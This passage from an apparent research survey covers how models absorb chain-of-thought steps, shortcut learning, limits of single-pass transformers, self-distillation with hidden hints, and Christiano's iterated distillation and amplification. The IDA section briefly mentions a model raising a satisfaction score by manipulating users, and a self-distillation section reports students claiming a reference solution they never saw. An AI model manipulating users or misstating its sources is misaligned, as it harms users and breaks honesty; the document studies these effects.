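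The difference between the training and test inputs may explain this. With modulus 3, each input is 0, 1 or 2. In training, the three values are equally common, so a sequence of 25 inputs adds up to 25 on average. In the test, 64% of inputs are 2 and the average total is 40. Only about 0.01% of training sequences have a total of 40 or more, compared with 58% of test sequences. A model that works from the total could fail on every sequence with a total of 40 or more and lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy in training, but 58 percentage points in the test.

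The same change in inputs is a much smaller shift for a slow model that writes every state than for a fast one that uses totals. Each of the slow model's steps depends only on the current state and the next input, which gives nine combinations for modulus 3. All nine are common in training, and none becomes much more than twice as common in the test. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a single MLP has trouble robustly learning the remainder of many inputs from evenly distributed training sequences.

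Models can also learn to answer directly without losing the slow mode. The researchers trained a model on chains of every length, with a prompt token indicating how long the answer should be. The model could then answer directly or write out every state. It did better on out-of-distribution inputs when it wrote out every state, while a model that had gone through the curriculum could not recover that performance.

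### A task where the copy is exact

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual deletion can produce agreement on every possible input. The task is to find the parity of some hidden bits. Suppose an input has five bits and the hidden ones are the first, third and fourth. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, those bits are all 1, so their sum is odd and the answer is 1. The chain of thought gives the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, then of all three: 1, 0, 1.

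The model is a simplified transformer with one layer. To answer directly, it computes

σ(Σ wⱼ xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the j-th input bit, wⱼ is its weight, and σ is a fixed function equal to 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. The model therefore needs a weight of −1 on each hidden bit and 0 on the rest. At each stage of the left curriculum, the target depends on one more hidden bit than before.

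For d input bits, training needs a number of steps per stage proportional to d and a batch size proportional to d³, up to a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final model gives the same answer as its full chain of thought on all 2ᵈ inputs, so it meets the strict definition of internalisation.

Learning parity from answers alone is hard for any method that uses only averages over the data. Researchers often use such methods to model gradient-based training. But a program that solves linear equations can easily find the hidden bits if the answers contain no errors. When some answers are wrong, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find them, but they have not proved it.

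The theorem does not apply to the counter experiments, where the MLP had to learn to compute remainders. In the parity model, σ is built in and gives the right answer for every total, including totals that are rare in training. Tsilivis and colleagues think this difference is the main reason the theorem guarantees exact agreement while the trained counters fail on unusual inputs.

### What one pass can compute

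Some procedures may be impossible to absorb with any training method. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of operations it can do in sequence in a single pass does not grow with the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a single pass can compute only functions in the class TC0. Fixed-depth circuits can compute these functions with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Each written token adds another pass that can build on earlier ones. Under some assumptions about the architecture, a transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length can simulate any finite automaton. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time.

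The conclusion that written steps reach functions beyond a single pass depends on the assumption that TC0 does not contain these larger classes. The standard example is computing the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects. A finite automaton can do this by tracking the current arrangement, but the task is as hard as any in NC1, the class of functions computable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a single pass therefore cannot do the task for lists of every length, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller.

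AI systems have recently settled several related problems, but not this one. OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November 2026 that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That result concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to evaluate polynomials. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a new lower bound on the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates. The bound grows slightly faster than the length of the list. But a shallow circuit can solve that problem by comparing every pair at once, so the bound does not separate the classes either. An OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson noted in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), but none of the limits above depends on that hypothesis.

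Some limits have been proved for simpler models. A transformer cannot compute parity for inputs of every length if each attention head can look at only one position. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results depend on the type of attention, the numerical precision and other modelling choices.

These limits do not explain why the counters failed. Adding up a list of small numbers and taking the remainder is in TC0. Circuit classes also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a large enough network could store the answers to all sequences of 25 inputs.

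Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Each input can be treated as a function that turns one state into another. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on. For 25 inputs this takes five rounds instead of 25 sequential steps. A hundred inputs would need seven rounds, so a network with only enough layers for five could not use this method on them. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that their curricula lead models to shortcuts of some kind, which can generalise less well than the step-by-step method.

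### A shortcut that confuses the order of subtraction

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, identified one such shortcut. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch to directly answer chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" The training problems had one to five steps, and all results were remainders after division by 23.

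When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of familiar length, 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal state with those from a slightly different problem and found that it had learned to work in order, computing each intermediate result at the end of an equation and passing it to the next equation in later layers. When they limited the model's attention to the current equation, it lost this ability completely.

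Unlike the four-layer counters, this model had more layers than steps. But its success depended on each equation always using the result of the one just before it. A second model, trained on the same equations in shuffled order, got only about 40% of five-step problems right.

The second model's errors depended largely on whether an equation subtracted a variable. In the example above, it can find c by adding the numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is instead b = 3 − a, the signs of the first two numbers must flip, since c is now 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1. When the equations were in the order of calculation, its accuracy on five-step problems was 92% if no equation subtracted a variable, 20% if one did and 4% if two did. About 32% of five-step problems contain no such subtraction, and these account for most of its correct answers. Its score would be lower on a test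 set with more subtracted variables, even if the problems had the same number of steps.

Lin and colleagues told four large language models from 2024 to answer without writing any steps, and found the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so length was not the main difficulty.

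### Why written steps can carry over to longer problems

A model that writes its steps can use one skill many times. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turn this idea into a bound. Suppose a model has learned from examples of single steps but has never seen the complete task, which takes T of them. Let Rᵢ be its average loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. If each step has k tokens and the loss on a token is at most B, the average loss on the final answer is at most

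(Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

If a step is wrong, the model must have given at least one of the step's k correct tokens a probability of at most one half. The average loss on that step is then at least (log 2)/k. This limits how often each step can be the first to go wrong, and adding up these limits gives the bound. The argument resembles the one for Atari players, where the penalty for errors could reach εT². Here only the final answer counts, so there is no second factor of T. A model that gets each of 20 steps wrong 0.1% of the time gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time.

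Because every step trains the same model, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows as √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples per step, so quadrupling the steps only doubles it. Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which a model that fits its training steps as well as possible does no better than this rate.

The bound assumes that the individual steps come from the same source in training and in use. If they do not, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the most the shift could change the loss of any model in the class. The written state must also contain everything the next step needs. In the paper's experiments with symbolic operations, models that wrote out their steps handled longer chains than they had trained on, provided they explicitly tracked the current state, while models without written steps did not.

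Errors can grow faster when answers are not simply right or wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, split the expected error of a written chain into two parts. One is the error on the final question when all the earlier steps are correct. This error can be small even for an unfamiliar problem, because the steps turn it into familiar ones. For example, a model that has seen only small products, multiplications by 10 and additions can find 7 × 26 from 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

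The other part comes from following the wrong chain after an early mistake. If the model writes 15 for 7 × 2, the final answer is 192 even if everything else is right. This part stays bounded, grows in proportion to the number of steps, or grows exponentially, depending on how strongly each step amplifies earlier errors. If nothing limits the amplification, this part can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is close to correct on each individual question, much as small errors could grow exponentially in industrial controllers.

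### Skipping some steps and keeping the rest

Absorbing steps does not always harm performance on new inputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two language models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on three tasks:

- Algebra in invented symbols: training problems had up to 7 variables and the hardest test problems had 10 to 14.
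- Addition: training used numbers of up to 3 digits, and in the hardest test both numbers had 4 to 7.
- Directions: the model works out which way someone faces after a series of turns, 10 in training and 21 to 30 in the hardest test.

A model first learned to solve problems in full, with an instruction stating how many steps to use. The researchers then asked it to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps, kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, and added them to the full ones. For the addition and directions tasks, they first had to supply some shortened solutions themselves. After five rounds of this, they trained a new model on the mixture, without the instruction.

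| Model and task | Hardest test, full steps only | Hardest test, mixture | Steps written on familiar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 7.9% | 8.1% | 3.2 → 2.4 |
| Llama 2, addition | 0.0% | 4.8% | 2.9 → 1.5 |
| Llama 2, directions | 42.0% | 51.8% | 7.0 → 6.5 |
| phi-3-mini, algebra | 4.1% | 11.1% | 3.2 → 2.8 |
| phi-3-mini, addition | 5.4% | 15.0% | 2.9 → 2.1 |
| phi-3-mini, directions | 62.7% | 73.9% | 7.0 → 6.1 |

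Accuracy on familiar problems stayed above 99% throughout. Longer training on full solutions did not produce the same gains. It lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the hardest directions test from 43.2% to 34.8%, while a model trained on the mixture for a similar number of steps reached 56.2%.

The training data for these models still included full solutions, and the models still wrote steps, so they did not have to do everything in one pass. On the hardest directions test, Llama 2 wrote an average of 19.5 steps after training on the mixture, compared with 19.4 before, so its higher accuracy there did not come from skipping more steps. The experiment shows that learning some shorter solutions need not damage the slow mode, which is consistent with the results of mixture training on counters.

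The addition results also show that written steps do not guarantee success on longer problems. After training on full solutions alone, Llama 2 got 100% of familiar sums right, but only 0.06% of sums where one of the two numbers had 4 to 7 digits. Two digits are added the same way in a longer number, but the model has to find the right ones among more digits.

### A task where written reasoning did worst

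Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, found a task on which written steps generalised worse than none. Each problem lists links such as "A is B" and "B is C", then asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on problems whose shortest path had 3 to 6 links, or hops, and tested them on 7 to 12. They compared five ways of answering:

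- Direct: the model answers at once.
- Written: the model first writes out the shortest path, which it learned from correct examples.
- Pause: the model processes six identical filler tokens before answering.
- Full latent: the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input, six times, without turning it into a word. It can still see the question when it answers.
- Bottleneck latent: the same, except that the model must answer from the six vectors alone.

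Neither latent model was trained on worked solutions. On familiar path lengths, both were nearly perfect, the pause model was close behind, and the written model did well but was weaker on the longer ones. On 7 to 12 hops, the bottleneck model did best, followed by the full latent model. The direct and pause models were clearly worse, and the written model was last.

The written model had learned a shortcut for choosing among several links at the start of a path. In the training problems, the correct link tended to lead to a point with fewer incoming and more outgoing links. When Cheng and Zhang rearranged links to reverse this pattern without changing the correct answer, the written model often chose the wrong first link and then the wrong candidate. The direct and pause models relied on a different clue, the number of links leading into each candidate. Changing either clue had little effect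 on the latent models.

This result does not contradict the bound by Liang and colleagues. In a counter, the next state follows from the current state and one input. The shortest path contains no dead ends, so a model must already know which branch leads to a candidate to write the first link correctly. Choosing that link gets harder as paths get longer, and the written text includes none of the search needed to choose it. A model trained to write down every point it had reached might do better, but Cheng and Zhang did not test one.

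The bottleneck model seems to carry out such a search internally. Cheng and Zhang took pairs of 8-hop problems that had opposite answers and differed only in two links halfway along, and moved one of the six vectors from one problem to the other. At the most effective step, this raised the share of answers that switched to match the other problem by 70 percentage points. Changes near the start of the path took effect at early steps and changes further along at later ones, as expected if the model works outwards from the starting point. The model used only six vectors for paths of up to 12 hops, so each must have covered more than one hop. Its accuracy hardly changed with five or seven vectors.

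## Self-distillation with hidden hints: a teacher that knows more than the student

Kalwar and colleagues' on-policy students learned to colour graphs from a copy of the same model that could read a full chain of reasoning. Many recent methods for training language models use a similar teacher, which sees privileged information, such as a hint or a complete solution, that the student does not. This teacher has more information than the student but is not always slower. The student often still writes out a shorter version of its reasoning, so these methods do not always produce a fast policy. They still test what a student learns when its teacher's answers depend on something the student cannot see.

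### On-policy distillation step by step

Most of these methods build on on-policy distillation. One round works like this:

1. The student writes a response to a training question.
2. The teacher reads the question and the student's response. At every position in the response, it gives a probability for each possible next token.
3. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions, usually by KL divergence.
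4. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average difference, and the student writes new responses.

As in DAgger, the student learns what its teacher would do in situations that the student's own errors create. *OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a 14-billion-parameter teacher to train a 3-billion-parameter student this way to answer questions with a search engine. Training on the student's own searches matters because even a slightly different query can return different passages. *OPDSearch+* then trained the student further with reinforcement learning, so the final scores do not show how much the distillation contributed.

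The KL divergence between teacher p and student q can be computed in either direction. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), penalises the student for giving a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), penalises it for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token to which the student gives almost no probability has little influence, even if the teacher gives it a high one.

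In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is a stronger model that sees the same input as the student. In self-distillation with hints, the teacher is the same model as the student, and its only advantage is a hint that the student doesn't see. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and rich feedback. The method needs no second model, and the teacher assesses every token, whereas a reward for a correct answer gives one number per response.

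Two versions appear in most of the experiments. In OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), the teacher sees a reference solution and the student minimises forward KL. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), the teacher usually sees one of the student's own successful responses to the same question and any feedback, such as error messages, and the student minimises reverse KL. Researchers usually compare them with reinforcement learning that has no teacher and makes responses with correct final answers more likely.

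### The gap that training cannot close

Let x be everything the student can see, which is the question and the response so far. Let h be the hint, p(a | x, h) the probability that the teacher gives to an answer a, and q(a | x) the student's probability for it. If several hints are possible, the average teacher is

p̄(a | x) = Σ P(h | x) p(a | x, h), summed over the hints.

For any one hint, the log ratio inside the KL divergence splits in two:

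log [p(a | x, h) / q(a | x)] = log [p(a | x, h) / p̄(a | x)] + log [p̄(a | x) / q(a | x)].

Now average both sides over the hints and over the teacher's answers. The last term does not depend on the hint, so its average is the KL divergence from p̄ to q. The average of the term before it is the mutual information between answer and hint given x, written I(A; H | x). It measures how much the hint reveals about the teacher's answer beyond what x already does. Therefore

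average KL from teacher to student = I(A; H | x) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

The student affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p̄. The best student therefore outputs the average of the teacher's answers over the possible hints, and the remaining loss is the mutual information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) prove this for language models.

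Suppose the teacher sees one of two equally likely hidden hints. One makes it answer "yes" with certainty, and the other "no". The best student answers "yes" half the time, and its loss is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever hint the teacher has. No student can agree with this teacher more than half the time on average. A student that says "yes" 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.92. The formula in *PAST* (2026) shows that training can remove only 24% of this loss.

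The gap is smaller when the hints matter less. It is 0.37 if the hints move the teacher only to 90% "yes" or 90% "no", and 0.06 if the question itself makes one of the two original hints 99% likely.

Minimising reverse KL instead gives the student the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across hints, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher splits its probability equally between A and B under one hint, and between A and C under the other. The ordinary average gives A half the probability and B and C a quarter each. The geometric mean gives B and C nothing, because each has zero probability under one of the hints. The student therefore gives A a probability of 1, although the teacher gave it only one half under either hint.

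A student can also lack information its teacher has for more than one reason. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) trains robots with a teacher that sees what happens next. The student cannot observe the future, and its compressed summary of its camera images leaves out some details of the present. A chess student that sees only the current board similarly lacks the game's history.

### Could the student work out the hint?

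The gap disappears if x determines the hint. *ViCuR* (2026) uses this fact to choose hints for models that answer questions about images. Its teacher receives cues drawn from the image, so the student has the same information in principle and only has to learn to extract it.

By this reasoning, the correct answer to a mathematics problem should not cause a gap either, since the problem determines it. Yang and colleagues reply that a problem can have many valid solutions, and that a student that cannot derive the hint has to treat it as unknown. Their reply is convincing for a solution's wording and method, which do vary. The difficulty with the answer is computing it. A student can find the answer if it reasons for long enough, but one that copies a confident teacher may commit to an answer before working it out.

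### Citing a solution that is not there

Yang and colleagues compared a hinted teacher with an ordinary, stronger teacher that was given only the question. With the ordinary teacher, the KL divergence between teacher and student fell steadily. With the hinted teacher, it dropped briefly and then levelled off near its starting value. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. Over 100 steps, the student referred more and more often to a solution it had not been given. In one response, it worked out an answer but then wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'".

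The derivation predicts the levelling-off but not the decline, since a student that matched the average teacher should not get worse. Yang and colleagues point out that each update uses one particular hint, and they split the update into the change the average teacher would cause and a part specific to that hint. The hint-specific part averages to zero over all possible hints, but a training question often comes with only one solution, so this part often doesn't cancel out. Nor does it shrink as the student improves. The student may therefore learn to guess the solution from the question. In the yes-or-no example, it could memorise which hint went with each training question and reach zero loss on those questions without learning anything about new ones.

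Yang and colleagues proved the split, but they did not prove that the hint-specific part causes the decline. *CEPO* (2026) also found a decline in separate experiments, where models trained with OPSD and SDPO both scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

### A confident style without the knowledge behind it

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how a hint changes a model's reasoning. They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek usually got wrong, and gave them to the model with various hints. They then counted how often the model used ten words that tend to express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm".

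| Hint | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its thinking section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The mutual-information gap does not measure the loss of words such as "wait". A model that has read a full solution rarely writes "wait", whichever solution it has read, so the teacher averaged over solutions rarely writes it either. The student can copy this confident style almost perfectly, but it lacks the solution that made the style appropriate.

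Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses it had written without a hint or 800 it had written with the full solution in view. Before this training, its accuracy was 54.8% on the 2024 AIME and 92.2% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell slightly, to 51.0% and 90.9%, after training on the unhinted responses, and much further, to 20.2% and 65.5%, after training on the hinted ones.

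Accuracy still fell when training was on-policy. SDPO with the full solution as the hint lowered it by about 40% on AIME and 15% on AMC23, another competition. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised AIME accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the thinking section from the hint made SDPO's drop in accuracy smaller. Updating the teacher along with the student made the drop larger, because as the student grew more confident, the updated teacher became even more so.

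The shorter, more confident responses could have been a side effect of some other harm. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten uncertainty words during reinforcement learning, without a hinted teacher. Responses again became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with SDPO. This is good evidence that losing expressions of uncertainty causes part of the harm. The penalty may also have removed useful checking, since "check" was one of the ten words.

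### Reasoning towards a known answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, used only the final answer as the hint, not a full solution. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, either without the answer or with the answer and an instruction to reach it. The researchers kept only responses with correct answers and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. This is ordinary fine-tuning on fixed text, not on-policy distillation.

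The model trained on unhinted reasoning scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training. The model trained on reasoning generated with the answer as a hint scored 78.9%, which is 16.2 points lower. The gap was 27.2 points on AIME problems and zero on the easiest level of MATH-500. Response length did not explain the gap, because cutting the unhinted responses to the length of the hinted ones still gave 95.0%.

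Seeing the answer did much less harm than being told to reach it. The drop shrank to 4.3 points when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive its own result first, and to 1.3 points when the prompt offered the answer only as a final check.

With the original instruction, the model stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of training responses, compared with 26.6% when it wasn't given the answer. The student learned to present an answer early without learning how to find it. Although its training examples were shorter than the unhinted ones, in the test it wrote about 29% more than the student trained without hints and failed to finish within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, where the model selects an answer instead of deriving one.

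### Good results on familiar questions

To explain why hinted training had early successes despite this harm, Kim and colleagues point to the similarity between the test and training questions. SDPO had done well on a chemistry dataset of 2,400 questions of only six main types, with 90% used for training and the rest for testing. Its programming results came from 131 problems used for both training and testing.

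The researchers varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by as much as a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind that of reinforcement learning. On competition problems from other sources, SDPO hurt performance more when it trained on fewer problems, and even training on the full set of 14,000 left the model worse than it was before training. A concise, confident method can work for a narrow set of questions, but on new kinds of problems the model has to detect when that method is failing.

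Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the programming experiment with separate training and test problems. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised the share of training problems solved by 18.4 points, even when those problems had new test cases. On new problems, SDPO lowered the score by 2.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7.

They also trained the model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. After SDPO training on chemistry, its chemistry score rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% after reinforcement learning. But its average score in biology, materials science, physics and software tool use fell by 16.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised that average by 1.6. Training on each of the four sciences with SDPO lowered the average on the other subjects by between 7.1 and 16.6 points, while training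 on tool use raised it by 0.9.

The shift can also occur within a single subject. In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry questions and tested it on harder, graduate-level ones from GPQA. During SDPO training, its accuracy on the harder questions fell from 40.45% to 28.62%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On new questions from the training source, SDPO reached 71.7%, compared with 65.8% for reinforcement learning.

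### Gains that did not come from the hint

In some experiments, the student improved for a reason unrelated to the hint. OPSD's developers had reported gains in mathematics with Qwen3. Their teacher had thinking on and saw a reference solution, while the student had thinking off and saw only the problem. To separate the effects of these two differences, Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's thinking mode and gave it the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table shows the student's average accuracy, with thinking off, on three mathematics competitions. Before training, it was 19.3%.

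| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| From a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Showing the teacher the correct solution did not help. The student improved only when the teacher was in thinking mode, and it improved most when the teacher saw no solution. The student had learned to reason at length even with its own thinking mode off. Across the Qwen3 models, its responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 69.9% of them contained a stray marker that normally closes a thinking section.

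Hossain and colleagues found the same influence by measuring where teacher and student differ. For Qwen3-1.7B, the prompt format that turns on thinking accounted for 55.0% of the KL divergence between them, and the solution's content accounted for 29.6%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the solution's content accounted for only 17.3%.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of the first training update with the direction that would most increase rewards on new mathematics problems. For the Qwen3 models, the updates from all 24 variants of OPSD pointed slightly away from that direction. The results for Olmo, a model from another family, were inconclusive.

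Access to a solution helps the teacher when the student is heading towards a wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues cut the student's responses off partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original response had ended in a wrong answer, Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. When the original had ended correctly, the figures were 99% with the solution and 95% without it. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest where it depends most on information that the student lacks. About 70% of OPSD's training responses never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit.

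### Teachers that see the same input

On-policy distillation looks better when teacher and student have the same information. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1-billion-parameter student to rank search results according to a user's instructions. In the on-policy version, the student produced its own rankings and the teacher scored them. In the offline version, the student imitated the teacher's scores on fixed examples.

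On queries from the training source, the two students were nearly tied. On 11 collections from other sources, the on-policy student scored 0.767 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.046 above the offline student. But the on-policy student learned from rewards instead of matching the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers had it match those probabilities on its own rankings, the gain was smaller. On a broader set of 126 tasks, offline imitation scored 0.656, on-policy matching 0.666 and on-policy rewards 0.681.

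The teacher scored 0.688 on the 11 collections, well below its student. Close agreement with the teacher cannot explain the student's higher score, since a perfect copy would have repeated the teacher's failures.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested separately whether a student can learn new facts and new skills from a teacher. Each "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise it. All students began with 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, using the result of each step in the next. One teacher also knew five more tables. Another knew no new tables but could solve branching problems, which require working out separate results and combining them later. The students wrote out every step.

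With reverse KL, students of the branching teacher solved 79.10% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had seen in training. Control students taught by an unchanged copy of the original student solved 0.72%. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered only 13.12% of single-step questions about those tables, and 0.54% of chains made up entirely of them. These figures are averages over four language models.

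The choice of KL direction explains much of the difference. A student that has never seen a table may give the right digit almost no probability, and reverse KL then barely raises that probability. Forward KL transferred much more of the factual knowledge, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training responses. Training on the student's own responses mainly helped the student carry out several steps in a row.

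A student can eventually memorise a new fact, because the same digit pair always has the same answer, so the gap need not be permanent as it is with a hidden hint. The branching skill carried over to new patterns because the student already knew every fact it needed and could see every input.

### Copying only what the student can use

The hinted methods that work best on new problems limit the teacher's influence where its preferences depend heavily on the hint. Hossain and colleagues do this by sampling eight responses per problem and training only on the shortest one with a correct answer, so their method cannot learn from problems on which all eight fail. The hint is usually another of the student's attempts, often a failed one. OPSD's average gain in mathematics fell from 3.05 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.14 with an 8-billion-parameter one, while the new method gained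 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size.

DemoPSD instead changes the target for each token to a blend of teacher and student,

target ∝ p^(1 − α) · q^α.

Here α rises from 0 towards 0.15 as the teacher and student disagree more, which pulls the target towards the student's own prediction. On GPQA chemistry, DemoPSD ended at 41.75% and SDPO at 28.62%. Their averages over biology, chemistry and physics were 54.38% and 46.47%, respectively. Li and colleagues treat these scores as indirect evidence that less of the hint leaked, because they did not count references to unseen solutions.

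Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, propose GeoSD, which replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance,

1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)).

Training to reduce this distance weights each token in proportion to √(p(a) q(a)). If the teacher gives a token 90% probability and the student gives it 0.01%, the token's weight is about a hundredth of what it would be if both gave it 90%. Forward KL would weight the token by the teacher's 90% alone. GeoSD also penalises the student for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

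Jukić and Titov trained three models on competition problems, with full solutions as hints. They tested the models on new problems from the same source and on four other sets, including AIME and MATH-500.

| Model | Test problems | Before | Forward KL | Reinforcement learning | GeoSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same source | 61.4% | 84.1% | 80.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Other sources | 51.9% | 43.8% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
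| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Same source | 53.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Other sources | 47.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Same source | 49.6% | 70.1% | 62.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Other sources | 43.7% | 37.8% | 46.2% | 49.4% |

GeoSD improved accuracy on the other sources by 5.7 to 8.6 points, while forward KL lowered it by 4.6 to 8.1 points despite large gains on the training source. The other sources are also mathematics, so they differ from the training source mainly in style and difficulty.

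The researchers also gave the teacher progressively more of each solution. Training with forward KL did harm even when the teacher had only a small part, and the most harm when it had the full solution. Results with GeoSD improved steadily as the teacher was given more. A detailed hint can therefore be useful if it moves the student only towards continuations to which the student already assigns a reasonable probability.

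GeoSD's students gave the highest probability to the teacher's most probable token but kept more probability on the alternatives than the forward-KL students did. To see how this affected final answers, Jukić and Titov had the students solve each problem from other sources 16 times. Among problems where more than 60% of a student's solutions agreed, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% for GeoSD as agreement increased, but fell from 53% to 43% for forward KL.

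## Iterated distillation and amplification: a safety proposal that needs faithful copies

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for training AI systems that are more capable than people but still act as people want. It works like expert iteration, with a person and many copies of a model in place of the tree search. The system's safety depends on the student staying close to its teacher, whereas in most of the earlier cases a student that departs from its teacher gives a wrong answer or loses a game.

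Christiano starts from a trade-off. Engineers can train a model to maximise some measure of success, such as how satisfied its users say they are. The model may then develop abilities that no person has, but it may also raise its score in ways nobody intended, for example by manipulating users. Training a model to imitate a person is less risky but limits the model to roughly what that person can do. IDA tries to get past this limit through repeated imitation:

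1. A model learns to imitate a person's answers.
2. The person answers harder questions with the help of many copies of the model, splitting each question into parts, giving each part to a copy and combining the results. This step is amplification, and the person and the copies together are the slow system.
3. A new model learns to give the team's answers directly. This step is distillation.
4. The new model replaces the old one in the team, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

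*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Waiting to see which design works better could take ten years. With IDA, a person could instead ask copies of the model to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks, and then weigh their answers. In later rounds, each copy can handle a question that once needed a team of copies. The person makes value judgements when combining the answers, such as which risks are acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn these along with the skills.

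If the copying were perfect and each team had five copies, the first model would stand in for one person, the second for 6 (the person plus five copies), the third for 31 and the fourth for 156.

### What each copy must preserve

The safety argument rests on three assumptions: the person is trustworthy, a trustworthy person working with trustworthy copies forms a trustworthy team, and a model trained to match such a team is also trustworthy. If all three hold, each successive model is trustworthy, but if one distillation fails, the next team will include untrustworthy copies.

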